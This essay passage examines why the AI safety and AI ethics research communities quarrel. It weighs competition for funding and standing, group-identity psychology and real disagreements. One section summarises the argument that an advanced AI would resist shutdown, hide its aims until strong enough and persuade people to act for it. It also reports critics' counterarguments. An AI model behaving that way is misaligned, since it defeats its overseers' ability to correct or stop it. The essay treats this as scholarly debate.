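Standing as the expert is the hardest of the three to share. Only one person can be the adviser a minister calls first, however much the field grows. Communities can divide standing by subject, as lawyers and accountants did, but that works badly when a government appoints people to advise on "AI risk" as a whole. Sociologists call rivalry for recognition, attention and authority "status competition", to distinguish it from rivalry for money. It can continue while both sides receive more money.

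### A smaller share of a larger pool

People who say that AI safety crowds out AI ethics usually assume a fixed pool of attention and money. Häggström points out that the pool may grow. If interest in AI safety makes people take the effects of AI more seriously in general, some of the new attention and money will go to AI ethics, perhaps enough to leave it better off.

Some invented figures show how much growth this takes. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on the two communities together, and AI ethics receives 80 percent of it. Its share then falls to 60 percent. What happens to its income depends on the new size of the pool:

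| New pool | AI ethics receives 60% | Change from $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $60 million | –$20 million |
| $120 million | $72 million | –$8 million |
| $133.3 million | $80 million | none |
| $200 million | $120 million | +$40 million |

AI ethics gains if the pool grows by a larger factor than its share shrinks. If its share falls from 80 to 60 percent, the pool has to grow by more than a third, and if the share falls to 40 percent, the pool has to more than double.

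Crowding out means that AI ethics receives less than it otherwise would have, so it can happen even when the field's income rises. Suppose that the arrival of chatbots would have raised the pool to $160 million without any help from AI safety, and that AI ethics would have kept its 80 percent share, or $128 million. If it receives $120 million instead, it has $40 million more than last year but $8 million less than it would have had, so both sides can cite accurate figures. A falling share, on the other hand, doesn't prove crowding out. If new donors add $40 million for AI safety alone, AI ethics still has its $80 million, but its share drops to 57 percent.

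People often judge how they are doing by looking at others. In *The American Soldier* (1949), Samuel Stouffer and colleagues found that men in the Army Air Corps, where promotion was quick, were less satisfied with their chances of promotion than men in the military police, where it was slow. Airmen saw more of their comrades promoted. In the last row of the table, AI ethics' income grows by half while AI safety's quadruples, and a researcher in AI ethics will probably notice AI safety's growth.

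An AI ethics researcher may also have good reasons to care about her field's share of funding. By the Matthew effect, students and reporters go where others have already gone, so a smaller share now could mean less money later. Total funding also doesn't show who receives the money. If an extra $40 million goes to company teams that check products for bias, a university critic of those companies may lose her post even as funding for AI ethics reaches a record high.

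### How each side tells it

AI ethics researchers can argue that they have been losing to AI safety because it has unusual advantages. Donors influenced by effective altruism fund much of the work in AI safety, and their shared philosophy lets them act together in ways that scattered funders can't. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, largely takes the ethicists' side. It attributes the attention given to extinction risk to a "tech elite" with enormous power over the conversation, and names Jaan Tallinn, a wealthy longtermist who co-founded leading centres for AI safety.

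Effective altruism also recruits students through groups at many universities, such as the one that heard Aaronson's 2022 lecture. On access to government, the ethicists can point to Britain's taskforce and the later removal of bias from its institute's remit. Häggström quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, as complaining that AI safety "sucks all the oxygen out of the room".

The case for competition is strongest for access to government, because ministers have little time and need few advisers. It is weaker for philanthropy, because AI safety's generous donors might not otherwise have funded AI ethics. Recruitment falls in between, since a student can choose only one career, though far more students now want to work on AI.

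AI safety researchers remember years in which well-known academics ignored their subject or treated it as a joke. Häggström describes AI ethicists who open their talks by derisively dismissing science-fiction scenarios as out of scope, sometimes with a reference to *The Terminator*. In a public debate in June 2023, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell of the parrots paper) dismissed existential risk as "just science fiction". Ridicule may have limited what safety researchers proposed. Häggström recalls that until recently they hardly ever talked about slowing AI down, for fear of looking like Luddites. After these years, safety researchers saw the attention of 2023 as overdue, and a call to stop talking about doomsday sounded to them like an attempt to push them back into obscurity.

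If competition explains the ethicists' anger, safety researchers should have been just as angry when they were being ignored. Häggström expected to find each side accusing the other of taking attention away from its concerns, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He found little more from AI safety than Hinton's comparison of extinction with bias and an occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky. The safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about the ethicists' work, only about being told to be quiet. Häggström is on the safety side himself, and this is his impression rather than a count.

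If Collins is right, hostility comes from disappointed ambition, not from scarcity alone. Journalists and officials had treated AI ethics researchers as the authorities on the harms of AI, and then began to call other people. Safety researchers had no such position to lose. They also had their own donors and seldom needed to ask AI ethics funders for money. These differences could explain why more of the hostility came from the ethics side. But a simpler explanation also fits, that the ethicists thought claims about extinction were false and harmful, and said so.

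### What should happen if competition is the cause

If competition explains the divide, hostility should rise when shared funding shrinks, because a grant to one side then leaves less for the other. It should also rise when new funding appears and nobody has an established claim to it. Britain's AI taskforce brought new funding in 2023, the year the quarrel became loudest. This is consistent with the explanation, but GPT-4 and the open letters arrived within months of the new money, so the timing doesn't show that the money was the cause.

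If competition explains the divide, the quarrel should also be worst where both sides compete for the same things, such as government posts, public grants and newspaper space. It should be milder over money that only one side could get, such as donations from effective altruists. People who want to advise ministers should be angrier than engineers who don't.

A boom in attention and funding should reduce hostility if researchers care mainly about how much they receive, but if they care about their share or standing, hostility can grow even as everyone receives more. Häggström cites early evidence suggesting that attention to AI ethics increased during 2023. If competition is behind the quarrel, this points to concern about share and standing.

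Collins's history suggests that separate funding does not prevent hostility between rival intellectual groups. In medieval China, Taoists, Buddhists and Confucians each had their own temples and income, and at times they debated before rulers who confiscated the losers' temple property. These disputes were some of the most hostile he describes. In Islamic Spain, Jewish and Muslim scholars served the same small courts and got on well, and Maimonides and Averroës came out of one network in Cordoba. AI safety and AI ethics resemble the Chinese groups in that they have separate donors and meetings, and governments now choose between them. If Collins is right, researchers who share a department and a funder should be more civil to each other than those who don't, even though they compete for the same grants.

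He also gives a reason to qualify the prediction about shrinking pools, which is that "strong positions split, weak positions unite". As Hindu orders took over intellectual life in medieval India, the Hindu schools divided, while the declining Buddhist schools merged their doctrines. The AI safety community's division over whether to halt work on superintelligence looks like a strong movement splitting, though its members may simply disagree about the danger. If public grants were cut but both communities still had to apply for them, the two should turn against each other. But if a government stopped listening to both and took its advice from people who want AI to advance faster, they should start to seek an alliance.

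## Group identity as an explanation

Competition for scarce goods can make groups hostile to each other, but social identity theorists think that people will also compete on behalf of a group when there is nothing to gain. If so, AI safety and AI ethics researchers could quarrel even if neither side had ever lost a grant or a committee seat to the other.

### The minimal group experiments

Henri Tajfel, a psychologist at the University of Bristol who had lost most of his family in the Holocaust, wanted to find out how little it takes to make people favour their own group. He planned to start with meaningless groups, where he expected no favouritism, and add real features one at a time until it appeared. But people favoured their own group even when the groups were meaningless. He described the work in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (Scientific American, 1970), and he and three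 colleagues published the full results in 1971.

The first experiment involved 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one Bristol school, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. The researchers flashed dots on a screen, asked the boys to guess how many there were, and privately gave each boy a label such as "overestimator" or "underestimator", which they had actually assigned at random. Each boy then divided points, worth a tenth of a penny each, between two other boys whom he knew only by code number and group. He could never give points to himself. The boys usually divided the points fairly between two members of the same group, whether their own or the other, but a large majority favored their own group's member when the recipients came from different groups.

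The second experiment examined what the boys were trying to achieve. The researchers formed new groups, supposedly based on whether each boy preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy chose one of 13 columns in a grid, and each column set the points for two recipients. Lemyre and Smith (1985) print a grid of this type in *Intergroup Discrimination and Self-Esteem in the Minimal Group Paradigm*. At one end, a member of the chooser's own group gets 19 points and a member of the other group gets 1. At the other end, they get 7 and 25. The total rises from 20 points to 32 from one end to the other, so a boy who chose 19 and 1 kept his own group's member ahead but gave the pair 12 fewer points than he could have.

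That grid can't show whether a boy wanted the most for his own group or the widest lead over the other one, because 19 and 1 gives him both. Other grids separated the two aims. These are four of the 13 columns in one of them:

| Own group's member | Other group's member | Total | Own group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 19 | 25 | 44 | –6 |

A boy who wanted as many points as possible for his own group would give his groupmate 19 and a boy in the other group 25, which is also the largest total. Open Textbooks' *Liking "Us" More Than "Them"* (2016) gives 8 and 3 as an example of what the boys chose instead, which left the groupmate with 11 fewer points but put him ahead. Tajfel and Turner (1979) reviewed this experiment and later ones in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* and concluded that people cared more about the size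 of their group's lead than about its profit, although fairness also influenced them.

John Turner, Tajfel's colleague at Bristol, helped him work out an explanation. People want to think well of themselves, and they define themselves partly by the groups they belong to. They can judge a group only by comparing it with others, so they try to make their own come out ahead. In the laboratory, participants could compare their groups only by money. Lemyre and Smith tested the link to self-esteem with 135 Canadian students. Students assigned to a "Red" group who could favour Red over Blue rated themselves more highly afterwards than Red students who had no chance to.

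Critics suspected that the boys were only doing what they thought the experimenters expected. Tajfel and Turner answered that few participants guessed the hypothesis, and that those who did often failed to act on it. They also asked why, if hints from the experimenters explained the result, it was so much easier to prompt people to compete than to cooperate. Their reply leaves open whether favouritism comes from human nature or from habits people learn from their culture. Most participants in such experiments had been white, middle-class students in rich countries. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, describe a 2025 study that found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though it was stronger in some than others.

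AI safety and AI ethics are far from minimal groups, since each has its own heroes, meetings and grievances. Minimal-group experiments show that people start taking sides without any of these, but they can't show how much of an actual dispute comes from taking sides, because members of real groups also have substantive reasons to disagree.

### Why similar groups quarrel

Tajfel and Turner thought people favour their group only when three conditions hold. They must feel that they belong to it, they must be able to compare it with other groups on some valued quality, and the other group must be similar enough for the comparison to matter. Turner tested the last two conditions on 144 male undergraduates, who discussed a topic in teams of three and then rated their own team's work and another's. He told them the discussion would measure verbal intelligence. Arts students, who believed this ability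 was important for them, favoured their own team more than science students did. On some measures, students also showed more bias against a team from their own subject area than against one from the other area. Tajfel and Turner admit that the results were complicated.

Similarity probably increases rivalry only up to a point. Rivalry should be strongest between groups that are similar enough to compare but different enough to tell apart. *Defining dimensions of distinctiveness* tested this prediction by varying how far apart two groups were and how much members differed within each group, and the results supported it. AI safety and AI ethics fit the description well. Both claim to understand the dangers of AI, and both advise the same regulators, but their members use different vocabularies and rarely mistake one another for colleagues.

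Judith White and Ellen Langer (1999) studied the hostility that minorities feel towards similar minorities, which they called horizontal hostility. They argued that members of a distinctive minority are most hostile to a similar group closer to the mainstream, because outsiders may confuse the two or treat the milder group as the reasonable version. White and colleagues later found that vegans were more hostile to vegetarians than vegetarians were to vegans.

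This idea predicts that the side further from power will be angrier. By the summer of 2023 ethics researchers were further from power than safety researchers, and in Häggström's experience they were also more hostile. The prediction fits earlier years less well. In 2016 fear of superintelligence was the eccentric position in universities, yet Crawford complained about it from the more respectable side.

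*The Social Self* (Brewer, 1991) offers another reason why neighbouring groups stay apart. Brewer thinks that people need both to belong and to stand out, so they identify most strongly with groups large enough to meet the first need and small enough to meet the second. She adds, in a passage quoted in *Optimal Distinctiveness Theory*, that this doesn't depend on whether others admire the group, and that what counts as distinctive changes with the context. Worrying about AI was distinctive in 2015, but much of the public did so after ChatGPT, so researchers who wanted to stand out had more reason to specify what worried them about AI.

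### Divisions that line up

In *Inequality and Heterogeneity* (1977), the sociologist Peter Blau compared societies where divisions cut across each other with societies where they overlap. If a town's factory and offices both employ Catholics and Protestants, a Catholic clerk has something in common with the Protestant clerks and will probably meet them. If all the Catholics work in the factory and all the Protestants in the offices, religion, class and friendship divide the town into the same two groups, and every dispute sets those groups against each other.

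Dora Lau and Keith Murnighan (1998) applied the idea to small teams. They used the term "faultline" for a line that divides a team by several traits at once. A team of two young engineers and two older lawyers has a strong faultline. It would be weaker if one of the engineers were old and one of the lawyers young. A faultline can stay dormant for years until a task or event makes the difference matter.

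When two communities differ on several traits, people may rarely find someone much like themselves on the other side, even if each trait has many exceptions. As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers differ on five traits, each with two possible values, and that 80 percent of one community have the first value of each trait while 80 percent of the other have the second. If the traits are otherwise independent, two members of the same community share any given trait 68 percent of the time, and two people from different communities share it 32 percent of the time. The chance that they share at least four of the five is 49 percent within a community and 4 percent across the divide.

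### Who belongs to each community

Opinions about who belongs to each side are much easier to find than figures. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects each side's complaints. Ethics researchers describe the safety community as mostly highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds and a few elite universities, and they doubt that such a group can represent humanity. Bristow and colleagues report this as a criticism and give no count, but they think differences in background and privilege may partly explain why the two sides value different things.

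Any count of men and women in the two communities would need to be compared with the AI field as a whole. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot study of people who work in AI, cites an estimate that women make up around 22 percent of the field. A safety community recruited at random from AI researchers would therefore be nearly four-fifths men, whatever its philosophy. AI ethics would then have the unusual membership, if it has as many women as people on both sides assume. About 61 percent of the study's own respondents were women, which shows how badly volunteers can represent a field.

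The August 2026 survey *Studying People to Study AI* covers both communities. Its 93 experts included 32 who worked mainly on technical questions, 26 on sociotechnical ones, 25 on governance and 10 on moral and philosophical ones. About 47 percent lived in North America and 44 percent in Europe, so many people on the two sides live in the same region. The researchers recruited most of the experts through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which they chose because it attracts both communities. People who attend such a conference may be friendlier to the other side than most.

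Discipline is the best-documented difference. Silva and Oduro found that 38 percent of safety papers examined the internal workings of models, compared with 2 percent of ethics papers. About 1 percent of safety papers and over 10 percent of ethics papers used studies of people. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, but 66 percent of ethics papers appeared at the general machine-learning and language-processing conferences where safety researchers publish. Silva and Oduro classified papers rather than researchers, using only titles and abstracts, and their narrow definition of safety leaves out general work on making AI systems reliable.

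There is less evidence about race. Silva and Oduro counted papers about race, which doesn't show the race of the people who wrote them. Silva did most of the work as a fellow of Black in AI Safety & Ethics, an organisation with both fields in its name, so at least some Black researchers have ties to both.

The usual source on politics is Aaronson's remark to his student audience about centrists and libertarians in alignment, which may be out of date or exaggerated. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has surveyed effective altruists several times and found that most place themselves left of centre. Not everyone in AI safety is an effective altruist, but the result suggests that the safety and ethics communities may differ less in whether they lean left or right than in which left-wing concerns they put first.

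### The social circle around AI safety

Friends, jobs and reading can divide people as much as gender or training. In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy treated the AI safety community as an "epistemic community", meaning people who share both values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four places where the community forms and passes on its ideas: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They didn't count the community's members.

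Ahmed and her colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student who worries about the ethics of what she is learning to build. She joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online forums about the future of AI. The people she meets encourage her to make a career of reducing AI risk, so she takes a job at a company that builds language models and spends her evenings reading papers posted on the community's forums. By then her friends, her career advice and most of her professional reading come from one community, even if she has never met an ethics researcher, let alone come to dislike one.

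Money helped to build this circle. In 2022 the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, gave grants to many organisations and projects that strengthened the effective altruist and longtermist communities. The fund closed within a year, when his exchange FTX went bankrupt, but Ahmed and her colleagues found the community still thriving. They also stress that its members now work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they influence what others think about AI.

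Insiders give a similar account. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety undervalues founders*, credits effective altruists and rationalists with popularising AI safety, and describes a culture that admires the "lone genius" more than people who build organisations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, avoiding academia's problems but perhaps losing some of its strengths.

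Ahmed and her colleagues say they didn't examine parallel communities, including AI ethics, in any depth. Their study therefore can't show that safety researchers are more insular than ethics researchers, who have a conference, institutes and networks of supervisors and students of their own. The four sites they chose also favour the part of the safety community closest to effective altruism. A doctoral student who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and never reads the forums would hardly appear in the study.

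Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified, 1,862 (85 percent) date from 2024 and 2025. Many of the researchers who wrote them probably came from ordinary machine learning and were not involved in the 2023 dispute. The circle that Ahmed's team described may still run the community's best-known institutions, but it may not include most of the people who now do safety research.

### Favouritism and hatred

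The boys in Tajfel's experiments gave the other group less than they could have, but none of them called it dangerous. Brewer later argued that people can love their own group without hating any other, and most people do. Researchers have also asked participants to hand out penalties instead of rewards. If group membership led directly to hostility, participants should penalize the other group as readily as they under-reward it. Some experiments have found that people discriminate less when they hand out penalties, but Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that only a few studies confirm this and that others find no difference.

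A defender of the identity account can point out that the boys gave up money for their own group to keep the other group behind, which goes beyond generosity to groupmates. But choosing 8 points for a groupmate and 3 for an outsider, over 19 and 25, cost the groupmate only about a penny. Nobody knows whether the boys would have made the same choice with a larger sum at stake, such as a week's pocket money.

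The experiments do suggest how favouritism might turn into hostility. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise a review of four decades of studies, in which people discriminated more after experimenters led them to see the other group as immoral. Each side of the AI dispute sees the other this way. Gebru and Torres connect AI safety with eugenics, and some safety researchers think the ethicists are gambling with everyone's lives. Such moral charges could account for the bitterness. But people who make them are acting on beliefs about the other side that might be correct, so the identity account depends on the disagreement it was supposed to replace.

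### Why the quarrel flared in 2023

The mix of men and women, and of engineers and social scientists, changed little in either community between autumn 2022 and spring 2023, so who belonged to each community can't by itself explain why the quarrel grew so loud in 2023.

Lau and Murnighan's idea of a dormant faultline may explain why the divide became prominent when it did. Bristow and colleagues note that the tension had existed for years and became more salient through the open letters, press coverage and social media posts of 2023. The review that Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise found that reminding people of their group membership was the most consistent way to make them favour their group. An open letter does this by asking people to put their names on a public list, and reporters then ask others which letter they would have signed.

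Tajfel and Turner argue that once this happens, people treat each other less as individuals and more as group members, and come to see the other side as all alike. They point out that Sherif easily broke up new friendships at his summer camps by putting friends on opposing teams. The same process would explain why people keep believing that every safety researcher is a strong longtermist.

Another possible explanation comes from Tajfel and Turner, who observed that low-status groups often accept their position and even admire the groups above them. Conflict comes when such a group rejects its low status and the group above it tries to preserve the difference. On this reading, safety researchers stopped tolerating ridicule in 2023, and ethics researchers defended their position as the authorities. A group can also accept losing status if it thinks the competition was fair, but ethics researchers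 thought billionaires and chief executives had helped to choose the winner.

Both answers fit the timing, but each depends on something outside the groups, either the letters and the press or a change in who had standing. Competition theorists explain the change in standing at least as well. Group identity explains why each side united so quickly, and why the two sides divided where they did, better than it explains the timing.

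### Predictions of the identity account

If group identity drives the quarrel, the same people should be more hostile when reminded which side they are on. A panel called "safety versus ethics" should produce more hostility than a seminar on interpretability with the same speakers. People whose traits cut across the divide, such as a sociologist in AI safety or an engineer in AI ethics, should be less hostile than typical members. Hostility should also fall as machine-learning researchers with no ties to effective altruism make up more of the safety field, even if neither opinions about extinction nor the division of funding changes.

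The group-identity explanation predicts some behavior that an explanation based on money does not. In Tajfel's experiments, people accepted smaller gains for their own group to keep it ahead of another. Researchers who behave the same way would reject a plan that doubled both sides' budgets if it left the other side with more, or oppose a rule they would otherwise support because the other side had proposed it. Researchers who only wanted funding or regulation would do neither.

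Brewer's theory predicts that many researchers will resist merging the two communities under a name such as "responsible AI", even when the merger would not otherwise harm them, because the broader name would no longer set them apart. Tajfel and Turner expect groups in an intense conflict to treat a member who changes sides as a traitor. On this view, a safety researcher who publishes with ethicists can expect to lose some standing among other safety researchers, however good the paper is.

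The group identity explanation would be hard to defend if researchers who agreed about the danger from AI got on well regardless of their training and friends, while researchers from the same department and social circle fell out over it. That pattern would suggest that the dispute is about AI itself, and that group membership matters mainly because people who think alike tend to gather in the same places.

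## Real disagreement as an explanation

The simplest explanation of the quarrel is that the two communities disagree about AI and have reasons for their views. Plenty of scholars disagree without disliking each other, so anyone who defends this explanation has to say why this disagreement turned bitter. One answer is that some people's beliefs, if true, make the other side's work harmful. A researcher who thinks talk of extinction is baseless and helps companies advertise their products has good reason to want it to stop, but one who thinks extinction is a real danger has no such reason to oppose work on bias, because that work does no damage even if it matters less. The lopsided complaints that Häggström found then follow from what people say they believe, without any claim about which side was losing standing.

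Five disagreements recur in the dispute. It matters whether each is factual, moral or strategic, because evidence can settle a factual disagreement but may not settle a moral one.

### How likely people are to lose control of AI

Häggström thinks the core issue is whether existential risk from AI is real. He argues that evolution built the human brain by trial and error, a crude search that is unlikely to have found the best possible design, so engineers should be able to build something better. When this will happen is harder to estimate. A well-known forecast from 2020 put the median about thirty years away, but by 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years.

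Häggström's argument about what such a machine would want comes from Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. According to their orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a highly intelligent machine need not care about people. According to their instrumental convergence thesis, a machine with almost any final goal will also try to keep running and gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal. It would therefore resist anyone who tried to switch it off, and it would benefit from hiding its aims until it was strong enough to act. Häggström adds that it wouldn't need robots, since it could persuade people to act for it.

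Critics reject different steps in the argument. Melanie Mitchell thinks a superintelligent system would care about human values. Häggström has replied to a similar objection from two philosophers that it confuses facts with values. A machine, he says, could know that people think killing is wrong without caring. Deborah Raji and colleagues argued in 2022 that people who worry about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note.

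Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, observed that sceptics mostly make their case in interviews and opinion pieces, so they wrote out three common objections as formal arguments. (Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.) One is the "checkpoints" argument, that a dangerous machine would need people to build it, supply its chips and electricity, give it access to weapons and leave it running, and that people could refuse at every point. Swoboda and colleagues accept that people can choose not to build the machine, and they see the pause letter as a practical use of this idea. They think the later checkpoints would fail, because a superintelligence would by definition surpass people at planning and persuasion. Their reply doesn't address sceptics who doubt that anyone can build such a machine.

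This disagreement is factual, and informed people can be very far apart on it. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent and the sceptics at 0.12 percent. The sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, so the figures don't show what AI ethicists think. Part of the gap was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), drawing on an interview with one of the researchers, reports that some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years.

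The two estimates lead to opposite choices about whether to halt the training of more capable models. Suppose a halt would cut the danger by a tenth, and the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people. On the worried group's estimate, the halt saves 160 million lives in expectation, which would justify almost any sacrifice. On the sceptics' estimate, it saves about one million, which a government might weigh against the benefits of faster progress in medicine. But a million lives is a great many, and people who dismiss the danger rarely accept even that figure. They distrust assigning probabilities to events that have never happened.

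### Whether forecasts count as evidence

AI ethics researchers usually start with harm that someone can document. For example, an auditor who finds that a hiring system rejects qualified women can produce the records, and the women can describe what happened to them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers deal with injustice and tangible harms, while safety papers deal with what capable systems might do. Only the ethics papers discussed participatory methods, in which the people affected help design or assess a system, and only the safety papers discussed what the world might be like after artificial general intelligence.

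Bristow and colleagues report that ethicists criticize safety researchers for assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence. An ethicist can add that anyone can invent endless disasters, and that without records nobody can tell a sound forecast from a fashionable one. Safety researchers answer that nobody would be left to document human extinction. If humanity gets only one chance to control a superintelligence, counting only past harms excludes the danger before anyone has examined it.

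Both sides could agree on every recorded incident and still disagree about how much evidence is enough to act on, so more records won't settle the disagreement. Courts demand stronger proof to convict someone than to award damages, because they think it worse to imprison an innocent person than to make the wrong person pay. In the same way, people who fear missing a catastrophe will accept weaker evidence than people who fear diverting help from known victims. The disagreement is therefore largely moral. It leads the two sides to opposite conclusions about whether a regulator should block a new model because of a worrying laboratory test, before the model has hurt anyone.

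The two communities do share some doubts about evidence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh closely examined the papers that engage with the other field and found that about three-quarters on each side discussed what it takes to support a claim about safety. Some ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks don't define what they measure. Two safety researchers found that a tool meant to detect whether a language model believes a sentence might only be detecting a word such as "not".

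### Whether harm begins with the system or its owner

Safety researchers often cite King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. The story shows how a system can do harm even when its owner is public-spirited and everyone involved means well, because nobody can specify everything they want.

AI ethics researchers look first at who owns an AI system. In their view, bias in AI reflects existing prejudice and inequality, which the technology amplifies. Specifying more precisely what a system should do doesn't necessarily help. If the police use facial recognition to follow protesters, for example, a system that never makes a mistake could be worse for the protesters than an unreliable one.

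The second argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, the argument from human frailty, takes this view further. It holds that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as greed or carelessness, which societies have reason to curb anyway, so they needn't spend much on studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks come from human failings. But they object that if every mistake counts as a failing, including carelessly handing research over to AI, the argument's main claim becomes trivially true and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

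Harm often depends on both an AI system and the organization using it. A biased hiring model harms nobody until a company uses it, and the company couldn't do that particular harm without the model. The disagreement is therefore mainly strategic, about which cause people can more easily change.

The clearest conflict is over whether developers should publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model, and the developer can't take them back. Safety researchers worry about misuse. In 2022, for example, researchers showed that a system built to find medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. Ethics researchers worry more about power and access, because if a few companies keep the weights, everyone else depends on their prices and policies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a researcher who warns that access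 to language models may be "colonial" if it costs too much. But the communities don't divide cleanly. Many ethics papers on open weights also deal with their risks, though they focus on who should be liable.

### Whose welfare comes first

Bristow and colleagues argue that the two communities would have different priorities even if they agreed on the probability of catastrophe. They think AI safety research mostly reflects utilitarian values, which favour the greatest total welfare, including that of future generations, while AI ethics reflects egalitarian or prioritarian values. Egalitarians want to reduce inequality, and prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Bristow and colleagues infer these values from what the communities study and don't cite a survey of researchers' moral views.

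In a hypothetical case, one policy gives 10 units of welfare each to 1,000 badly off people, and another gives 1 unit each to 20,000 comfortable people. A utilitarian chooses the second because it produces 20,000 units in total, while the first produces 10,000. A prioritarian who gives three times as much weight to benefits for badly off people values the first at 30,000 and chooses it instead.

Developers can face a choice between total welfare and the interests of the worst off when they add a safeguard. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a finding that some methods for making language models less toxic also biased them against marginalised groups. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare would use such a method if it helped most users more than it hurt the minority, while someone who puts the worst off first would wait until engineers had fixed the bias.

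This moral disagreement explains less of the dispute over extinction risk than people often suppose. Extinction would kill the worst off along with everyone else, so a prioritarian who believed the 20 percent estimate would have good reason to be alarmed. The two approaches differ more when the risk is small. A longtermist can still argue that trillions of future lives outweigh the low probability, while someone who puts the worst off first may think that people suffering now have a stronger claim than people who may never exist.

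### Whether to work with AI companies

Safety researchers can defend working inside the companies by arguing that only insiders can study the most capable models before release and change how developers build them. In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger Leclerc compares most ethics researchers to a restaurant critic who has never been allowed in the kitchen. He compares safety researchers employed by the companies to a building inspector on the construction company's payroll, who may be honest but is harder to trust.

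Bristow and colleagues describe another difference that underlies this one. Many AI safety researchers think that competition between companies and countries largely determines what developers do, so if someone will build the technology anyway, it is better that careful people take part. Ethics researchers think developers have real choices and should answer for them, so a critic who joins a company lends it credibility. They also think talk of extinction benefits the companies by making their products sound powerful and attracting investors and recruits.

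The disagreement is strategic, but it depends partly on how much insiders can change what a company does, which is a factual question. The ethicists have some relevant experience, since Gebru was working at Google when she and the company fell out over the parrots paper. Häggström, from the safety side, also says that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic give "at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead. If a student has an offer from a company's safety team, ethicists will tell her to refuse it and safety researchers will tell her to accept, although a safety researcher who wants to halt work on superintelligence may also tell her to refuse.

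### When each side explains the other

Häggström argues that existential risk is real, then turns to the ethicists who deny it. He finds that they rarely say what is wrong with the arguments, and that when they do, their answers "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". He therefore offers psychological explanations, which he calls the most speculative part of his essay. One is that speakers who keep joking about science fiction may eventually persuade themselves that AI safety is silly. Another is that many ethicists, including Gebru and Torres, see every social problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and accept weak evidence against a danger that would kill everyone because it doesn't fit that picture.

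Bloor's symmetry principle would require Häggström to explain his own side in the same way, but he doesn't. He mentions that many safety researchers come from effective altruism and longtermism, but treats this only as a problem of persuasion. He says that talk of people living millions of years from now makes the danger sound remote, so safety researchers should stress that AI might kill everyone alive today within years. He doesn't ask whether effective altruism made them more inclined to believe in the danger.

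A matching explanation isn't hard to construct. People who discuss extinction with their friends every week may come to find it plausible through repetition, and people who rank problems by the number of lives at stake will be drawn to it. Häggström himself notes that estimates of when powerful AI will arrive get earlier the closer one gets to San Francisco. Employees of the AI companies may know more, since they see new systems before anyone else. They may also be copying their colleagues, or people who already expect powerful AI soon may move to San Francisco.

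Häggström could answer, as Laudan would, that his reasons are enough to explain his belief, but the two sides dispute whether those reasons are good. His evidence about the ethicists is thin, since his one worked example is a debate he had in October 2023 with the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum. Swoboda and colleagues give him some support, because they stated the sceptics' arguments carefully and still found them inadequate. But they also found that sceptics seldom publish in academic journals, so a shortage of detailed arguments could reflect where ethicists write about extinction rather than a lack of reasons.

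Gebru and Torres do much the same from the other side. Their engineering argument stands on its own, but on its web page about their paper, DAIR also tells readers to "look under the hood" when someone talks about existential risk from AGI. Their history covers the people who want or fear AGI, but not the people who criticise them. A history of the critics might begin with scholars trained in critical theory, who learn to ask whose interests an idea serves and would probably look for an ideology behind AGI whatever the evidence. It might also include the point that someone who had lost a job at Google would find the companies' talk of safety hollow.

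Bristow and colleagues quote a remark by Bender that almost reverses Häggström's theory that the ethicists can't grasp a danger that threatens everyone. She thinks elites focus on extinction because they are "unlikely to experience harm from 'AI' unless everyone else on the planet does first". Each may be right about some people, but neither claim helps estimate the danger.

### How identity could affect which arguments people hear

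The five disagreements are partly independent. Someone could believe that loss of control is likely, that the companies are to blame, and that nobody should work for them. Bristow and colleagues point out that many people hold combinations that fit neither stereotype. Still, the positions cluster often enough for the stereotypes to exist. Some of this clustering is logical, since a person who thinks catastrophe is likely has more reason to rely on forecasts, but logic doesn't explain why she should also be a utilitarian.

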